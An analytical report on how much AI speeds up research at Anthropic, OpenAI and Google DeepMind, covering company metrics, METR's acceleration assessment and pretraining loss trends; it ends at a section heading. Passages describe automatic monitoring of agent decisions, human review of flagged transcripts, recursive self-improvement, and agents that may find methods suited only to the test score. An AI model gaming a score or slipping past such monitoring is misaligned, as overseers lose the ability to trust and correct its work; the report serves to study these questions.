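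## What AI companies report about their own research

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent run time. A few measure output, meaning useful, finished research work, such as a repaired training run or an experiment that settles a question. Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring progress, the rate at which the models improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss record in December.

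Activity can grow enormously while progress changes much less. Anthropic's main figures are:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times (third quarter of 2026) |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output, compared with working without AI | – | 4 times (March 2026) |
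| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

### Claude's share of the code

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the company's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic counts the lines that engineers add to its production code and works out which came from Claude. This method probably understates Claude's share, because it misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include files that ordinary programs generate. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

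The news site Infobae reported in October 2026, citing an Anthropic securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The share can apparently vary by about ten points depending on how contributions are counted, so the real rise since May may be small.

The share also doesn't measure how much more work gets done. Claude can reach 90% by writing the code engineers used to write, or by adding nine lines for every line they write. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued in 2025 that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

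Code per engineer comes closer to measuring output. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 when Claude could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to Infobae, the filing put the figure at over 45 times for the third quarter.

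Treating the 45-fold figure as labour uplift gives an oddly high result in the growth model. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, 45 times the labour would make software improve almost 7 times as fast. METR's estimate of a doubled overall pace in October would require software to improve only 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Either most of the extra code adds little to research, or labour matters much less than it does in the model.

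Some of the extra code is useful but has little to do with training. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors (failed requests from one program to another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't free four years of anyone's time for research.

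### What the staff think they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. It told them to consider only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about 4 times as much.

Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Many people may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Nobody measured how long the same projects would have taken without AI.

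There is also a dispute about how much a fourfold gain would speed up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as roughly a 40-fold uplift and argues that the figure is far too high if uplift means researchers work that much faster. Its own guess is about 5-fold.

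In the growth model, this is a disagreement about $\alpha$, the weight of labour in research. If a 40-fold uplift is needed to make software improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, $\alpha$ is between 0.25 and 0.3. If a 5-fold uplift is enough, $\alpha$ is between 0.57 and 0.68. The poll can't show which is right because it covers only one of the two quantities.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, between the two positions, a true fourfold uplift would double the pace of software progress and make overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

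### Agents waiting for people

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence on output than an opinion poll. The effect is not limited to code, since sales staff closed more deals and the company processed more contracts. But early adopters may have been getting more productive anyway, and none of these outputs is a research result.

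By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. This doesn't amount to six extra employees for each existing one, because somebody has to direct the agents and use what they produce. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents achieve.

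Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and code review has become slower relative to the rest of the work because engineers have far more code to check. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before anyone merges it. Tested on old code, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

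Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little. If researchers already start every experiment worth running, restarting idle agents sooner would increase agent hours without increasing progress.

### The share of research that Claude leads

The 26% figure comes from an attempt to measure the work directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it together with measures of how people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. The method, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it, has four steps:

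1. Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model research and development.
2. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people at the company carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involvement.

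The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had used it to rate over sixty research tasks and called its list a "best first attempt". ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of level 4, where AI leads: Claude can do most of the task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. In August 2026, about 26% of the work had reached this level and none had reached level 5. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

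Using a second Claude as the judge protects against a single careless rating, but not against a bias that both models share. If Claude tends to overrate Claude's abilities, the judge probably will too. Having people who do the tasks rate even a small part of the list would help show how large this problem is.

The work also changed less suddenly than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. A task counts only once it reaches level 4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all up to it.

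The percentage also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% of tasks that Claude led had taken 26% of researchers' time, and Claude cut that time to zero, researchers would finish their work 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most other tasks, or smaller, because people still have to supervise and experiments still take time to run.

The figure is more informative about human direction. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, sees Anthropic's charts as a sign that research is getting closer to full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the same reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. These views are compatible, because Anthropic's researchers have handed over more of each task within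 a practice that already existed.

Supervision can also become quite limited before a task reaches level 5. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that automatic monitoring blocked about one in 47,000. Other software flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these go to a person.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, the company announced it had met the first target.

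OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks while people direct it. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate or limit on how much help the system may need. Fortune reports that the automated researcher, which is still due in March 2028, would also set its own research questions.

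Much of the supporting data measures activity. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours, or one agent per researcher running day and night. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

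OpenAI also reports how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, as judged by an AI classifier and counting only tasks with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, and the intern's longest tasks are several times as long as these.

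Researchers also ask for less technical help. Posts in one of OpenAI's main support channels have declined, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This is fairly good evidence that agents remove a real delay, because researchers have no obvious reason to stop asking for help they still need.

People still do almost all of the planning. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories, and found that every category had grown since January. Code for research and infrastructure was already the largest category in January, and run monitoring and technical help grew notably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. Plans are shorter than programs, so token counts probably understate the agents' part in planning. But OpenAI also says that people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

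Each active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot over this period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

An episode in the same month suggests that this computing power is scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a new model, because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently already had other experiments waiting for processors, so adding agents to propose more experiments would mainly lengthen the wait.

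OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures of activity. Its staff have the general impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but the company doesn't quantify the acceleration.

### What self-reporting does to the numbers

Both companies sell coding agents, so heavy use by their own researchers is good advertising. They also choose which figures to publish. OpenAI acknowledges that some indicators, such as the amount of code, are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that better measures of research progress are difficult to build. The easily collected figures therefore appear first, and they also grow fastest.

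Anthropic also has a policy interest in reporting a steep rise in automation, because such a rise strengthens the case for a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company published the 26% figure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic said it published the figure to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what the public knows.

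Companies also have incentives to report that AI speeds up their research only a little. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, which is easier to defend if the speedup is small. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on whether a company is describing its models' usefulness or their safety.

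Companies keep the most useful evidence secret because they compete with each other. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the evidence could help other developers. An October report offers a rare look at how companies pursue self-improving AI, according to *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026).

Loose definitions make it even harder to compare companies. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models, according to ABC News. Anthropic's index, by contrast, has a scale and a list of tasks, so someone with access could repeat the measurement to check the result.

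A few details make simple exaggeration less likely. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines of code, which removes one reason to inflate the count. It also published a check that makes one of its own results look much weaker.

Anthropic tested its models' research judgement on 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and the later Mythos Preview's in 64%.

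All the researchers' choices in this set had room for improvement, so Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in that test. Knowing the outcome probably affected the judge in both tests, because hindsight favors choices that worked over those that failed. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign that newer models make better suggestions. It doesn't show that Claude would choose better than a researcher over a whole project, where nobody knows in advance which moments will be detours.

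### A strong result that did not transfer

The Anthropic safety experiment in which agents far outperformed two human researchers is a clearer case of agents producing output. Its subject was weak-to-strong supervision, the training of a strong model under a weaker one, and the score was the share of a gap that a method closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

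Here $s$ is the strong model's score after training under the weak supervisor, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's score, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The people closed 23% of the gap, and the agents closed 97%.

Nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They worked 800 hours in total, or about 90 hours each. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours in total, so the agents used about ten times as many hours to close about four times as much of the gap. People might also have done much better with ten weeks, but the agents needed only a few days, and their computing cost $18,000, or about $22 per hour of work.

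The methods did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic sells, possibly because agents that try hundreds of ideas against one score will find some that suit only the models in the test. The 97% figure measures output in the experiment rather than progress in the company's real models. The problem also had a clear floor and ceiling, which most questions in frontier training lack.

### A small result that reached Gemini

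Google DeepMind reports that work by AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it announced in May 2025, was used in a frontier training run. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and further changes build on the best ones.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on AI processors. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split the multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

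The two percentages differ so much because the kernel accounts for about 5% of the training time, so even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved no more than that. Reporting only the 23% would describe the agent's output accurately but mislead readers about its effect on training.

A 1% saving is a compute multiplier of 1.01, which is worth a lot of money on a frontier run. But to triple software efficiency in a year, as in the growth model's example, a company would need about 110 separate gains of this size, or roughly two a week. It would also have to keep finding new parts of the process to improve, since each part has a limit, as the kernel does.

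AlphaEvolve has the form of a feedback loop, because Gemini helped make later Gemini models cheaper to train, and those models can run AlphaEvolve in turn. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the system described the gains as moderate and each round of the loop as taking months.

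## METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to many of its internal records. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. It published its conclusions on 5 November, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

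METR's study is a fairly direct test of the second link in the chain, in which added research output makes models improve faster than their earlier trend. It measured the models that came out of the research rather than inputs such as lines of code and hours of agent work.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, headcount, records of AI use, and benchmark scores for released and unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it studied, which also includes measures from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute in each area, and forecasts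 for a future model.

METR worked only from records and interviews, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic removed. The published text omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this material might not have settled much, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that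 its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. However, Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that its conclusion merely reflected its expectations.

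### How to measure a change of pace

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical model behind the public index, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimates the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

$$p_{mb} = \sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

Here $p_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model gets a high $C_m$ by scoring well on benchmarks where most other models score poorly.

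The next step is to plot capability against time. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. A trend that changes slope at time $t_0$ has the form

$$C(t) = a + b_1 t + (b_2 - b_1)\max(0,\; t - t_0)$$

where $b_1$ is the slope before the change and $b_2$ the slope after it. The acceleration is the ratio $b_2/b_1$. METR put the change in October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9. The later slope is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. The earlier slope must then have been about 15.

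Because the index is roughly logarithmic in effective compute, doubling its slope roughly squares the factor by which effective compute grows each year. On the public index, 6.5 points correspond to 2.7 times the effective compute. If AECI points are worth about the same, 15 points a year means a tenfold gain in effective compute, and 29 points a year means a gain of almost ninetyfold.

### Why the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9

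METR reports several figures for the same acceleration:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models or, more importantly, from the assumptions behind the scale.

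Those assumptions matter because capability has no natural unit. Suppose one model raises the score on an easy benchmark from 70% to 80%, and a later model raises the score on a hard one from 10% to 20%. Whether the second improvement is larger depends on how task difficulty is distributed. If the hard tasks are similar in difficulty, a small gain in capability solves many of them, and recent progress looks less impressive. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the distribution assumed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

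At 1.1, the acceleration almost disappears, so the index alone can't establish that the pace has doubled. METR's overall judgement also draws on other evidence, much of it withheld. METR calculated from numbers in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and this supporting figure did become public. Most of the team agreed on a figure of about two.

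According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap between the 1.4-fold and 1.9-fold figures. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise only corrects that underestimate of the models' ability. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case including those models makes the comparison worse.

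The estimated acceleration depends as much on the pace before October 2025 as on the pace since. METR notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If the normal pace had been 21 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.4.

Comparing Anthropic's progress with that of the industry's best models might give a smaller figure for its acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* includes a comment on METR's study, which points out that progress at the frontier had already sped up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models produced that change, while Anthropic's continued at their old pace until late 2025. By this comparison, Anthropic's recent speedup partly reflects catching up to a pace OpenAI had already set.

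### One large jump or a steeper line

The released models also fit a simpler explanation, that Claude Mythos Preview was one large step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but considers it a valid reading of the public data. Mythos was a new family of models, more capable than Opus. A company that builds a much larger model can gain many points at once and then go back to improving at its old speed.

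To allow for such a jump, the trend needs an extra term that adds $J$ points to every model from the date of the jump onwards. If the jump is the only change, later models lie on a line parallel to the old one and $J$ points above it, but if the slope has also changed, they move further and further from the old line.

Based on the newest unreleased models, METR considers a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz reports that including internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report to 1.9.

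This answer works against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the points quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gives a ratio of 1.69. The delay allows time for the new model to affect its successors, since researchers have to learn to use it well and the next model has to finish training.

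There are too few models to choose between these versions with confidence. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it compared several curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and separate lines that allowed both a jump and a new slope. It chose between the straight and bent lines using a statistical score that penalises extra parameters, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits the data better.

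A slope fitted to only a few points can also reflect temporary effects. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining models rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line at 27 to 29. This difference can't last, because the cheaper models would soon overtake the best ones. One possible cause is distillation, with Anthropic training its smaller models on the outputs of Mythos.

The jump reading still implies a sizeable acceleration and mainly changes its timing. dprkay currently guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old pace only recently. That history would look more like recursive acceleration than METR's single bend does, because the pace would still be rising. But the guess is based on a few noisy points, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise.

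### How METR attributes the speedup to AI

A faster pace could come from more computing power, more people, better ideas or help from AI. METR's argument takes these apart in several steps, and outsiders can check only some of them:

| METR's conclusion | Confidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores have risen faster since October 2025 | Depends on the analysis | The published scores |
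| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Confident | METR's word, since it worked from internal compute data |
| Other causes besides AI played a large part in late 2025 | Probable | Some staff comments, with at least one cause redacted |
| AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration | Substantially uncertain | Very little, since the reasons are redacted |
| No clear bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | A forecast | Very little, since the analysis is redacted |

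The most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is training compute. If Anthropic had started enlarging its training runs more quickly, its models could have improved faster without any help from AI. METR is confident that this did not happen. However, dprkay notes that METR may mean only that compute did not start growing faster, which could still leave room for a one-time jump from a single unusually large run. The finding also does not mean that Anthropic progressed without extra compute, since its training compute could have kept growing at the old rate.

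Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI the team now tries far more ideas. The often-quoted 12-fold uplift comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a more formal staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing.

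METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is subjective and applies to October 2026, not the whole year. The main analysis gives a 1.9-fold acceleration, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI implies a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. The same share of the 1.4-fold figure implies about 1.3. The estimate of AI's contribution is therefore uncertain partly because the size of the overall acceleration is uncertain.

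The comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes the strongest case for a different cause. OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speedup of about twofold, roughly a year apart. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup, which most people attribute to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's speedup looks similar, so it may have come from the same technique, adopted later.

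METR's account partly agrees with this, because it gives causes other than AI a large role in late 2025. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic took a similar view when it released the model, accepting that the trend had bent upwards but crediting advances by human researchers. The dispute is about what has kept the pace up since then. Cotra reads METR as saying that the speedup began for a mixture of reasons and that AI is now the main reason it continues. If that is right, the early causes must have faded at about the time AI's help grew. This is quite possible, since the easiest gains from a new technique come first, but the evidence that would show it is among the material Anthropic removed.

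Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that data from OpenAI are indirect evidence against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar speedup should be visible at OpenAI. But charts that OpenAI published in November show that researchers' use of AI had risen about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

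This is a reasonable objection, but experiment counts are a poor measure of progress. If processors are scarce, researchers can't run many more experiments however much help they have, but AI may help them choose better ones or learn more from the results. The two companies may also use their agents differently. The flat count is better evidence that compute has become a constraint at OpenAI than that AI has had no effect at Anthropic.

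*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR as finding no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of compute for experiments would be the natural candidate, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't see how METR dealt with it. Another possible limit is that the best algorithms may help only in ever larger training runs. Anthropic's compute is still growing, so its recent progress isn't a direct test of this, but Davidson counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as some evidence against such a limit.

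### Tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate applies to what it calls well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of such tasks, but much of the work of training a frontier model is not well specified, such as choosing which experiment should get the next large block of computing time.

The same bias could exaggerate the acceleration. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, so it improves models most on the kind of task found in benchmarks. If a company put more effort into reinforcement learning, its index could rise much faster while its models' judgement on open-ended problems improved at the old pace.

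Anthropic's choice of benchmarks may add to this. Todd compared the two indexes earlier in 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's is influenced more by progress in advanced mathematics. That would make AECI a narrower measure of general ability, but perhaps a better one for studying the feedback loop, because a model needs to code and run experiments to help build its successor.

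Most of the index's benchmarks were also already too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain than those of earlier models. When a model gets nearly everything right, a few extra correct answers can greatly change its estimated capability. The most recent models, which are the hardest to score accurately, have the most influence on the new slope.

METR has run into the same problem outside Anthropic. Two weeks after the assessment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. This supports the general picture of fast progress but can't confirm the 1.9-fold figure, which depends on models METR could not test itself.

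### Which links the study supports

The evidence is strongest for the second link. Models at Anthropic have very probably been improving faster than their earlier trend, since METR's main analysis, most of its alternative analyses and dprkay's refits all show an acceleration, though its size varies widely between them. It is less certain that added research output from AI caused this. METR concluded that it did, and this deserves some weight because METR had good access and had expected little acceleration, but its reasons remain secret.

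The study's evidence for the first link, in which a tool adds research output, comes from interviews and rough polls. These make it plausible that AI adds a lot of output, but they don't measure how much.

Recursive acceleration should make the slope keep rising, so a steeper straight line is not enough to show the third link, from better models to better tools. OpenAI's trend after 2024 was also steeper and roughly straight, and few people think agents caused it. One year of scores from one company is too short a record to show whether the slope keeps rising, especially since a model's score on the index reflects the work that went into building it, and its own contribution to research appears only in its successors' scores.

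If METR is right that AI's share of the speedup grew during 2026 as the models improved, that gives some support to the third link. Davidson's conclusion that research labour now rises quickly with capability depends on the 80% estimate, so all the uncertainty about the withheld evidence applies to it too.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic came mostly from researchers working faster with AI, with people still directing the work.

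The study also covers every kind of help AI gives research at Anthropic. Researchers may use Claude to write experiments, analyse results, search for earlier work or talk through ideas, all of which can improve the next model. METR gives no separate figures for the stages of model training, so agents that run and repair training jobs may account for most of the speedup or only a small part of it.

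## What pretraining loss records show

METR's study of Anthropic measured finished models, whose scores depend on every stage of training, whereas pretraining loss depends only on the first stage. OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times as fast as it did in the previous four years. AI agents could have caused the speedup, but so could repairs to a stalled pretraining programme.

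### How to calculate loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to every token that could come next, including "chocolate". The loss is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right one:

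$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The three negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Raising $e$ to this power gives a perplexity of 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely tokens. If a better model gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/4, the loss falls to 1.16.

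Computer code is easier to predict. On OpenAI's test code, the loss has fallen from about 0.99 to 0.76, so the typical probability of the right token has risen from 37% to 47%. These gains multiply across tokens, so the better model gives a passage of 100 tokens a probability about ten billion times as high.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 1.1 bits per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

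Developers measure loss on the base model, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it does not depend on those later stages, as Kaplan says. Letting a model reason at length doesn't lower its loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A fall in loss must therefore come from a change in pretraining, such as a larger run, a better architecture or more suitable data.

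### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The company tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The table combines figures that overfeed.news took from OpenAI's post with figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's reply. The dates and capability scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

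| Model | Date | Loss | Score on the public capabilities index (ECI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 146.8 |
| First model with major mathematical results | 2026 | 0.76 | – |

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a noticeably lower loss. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on the capabilities index rose by 26 points, to 152.0. Almost all of this progress must have come from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

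Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the loss record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

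The first of the two lines averages two periods with very different rates of progress. Loss fell by 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the next fourteen months. The new slope is only about twice as steep as the one OpenAI achieved in 2022, so much of the sevenfold ratio comes from the slow progress in those fourteen months.

### How much effective compute the new slope requires

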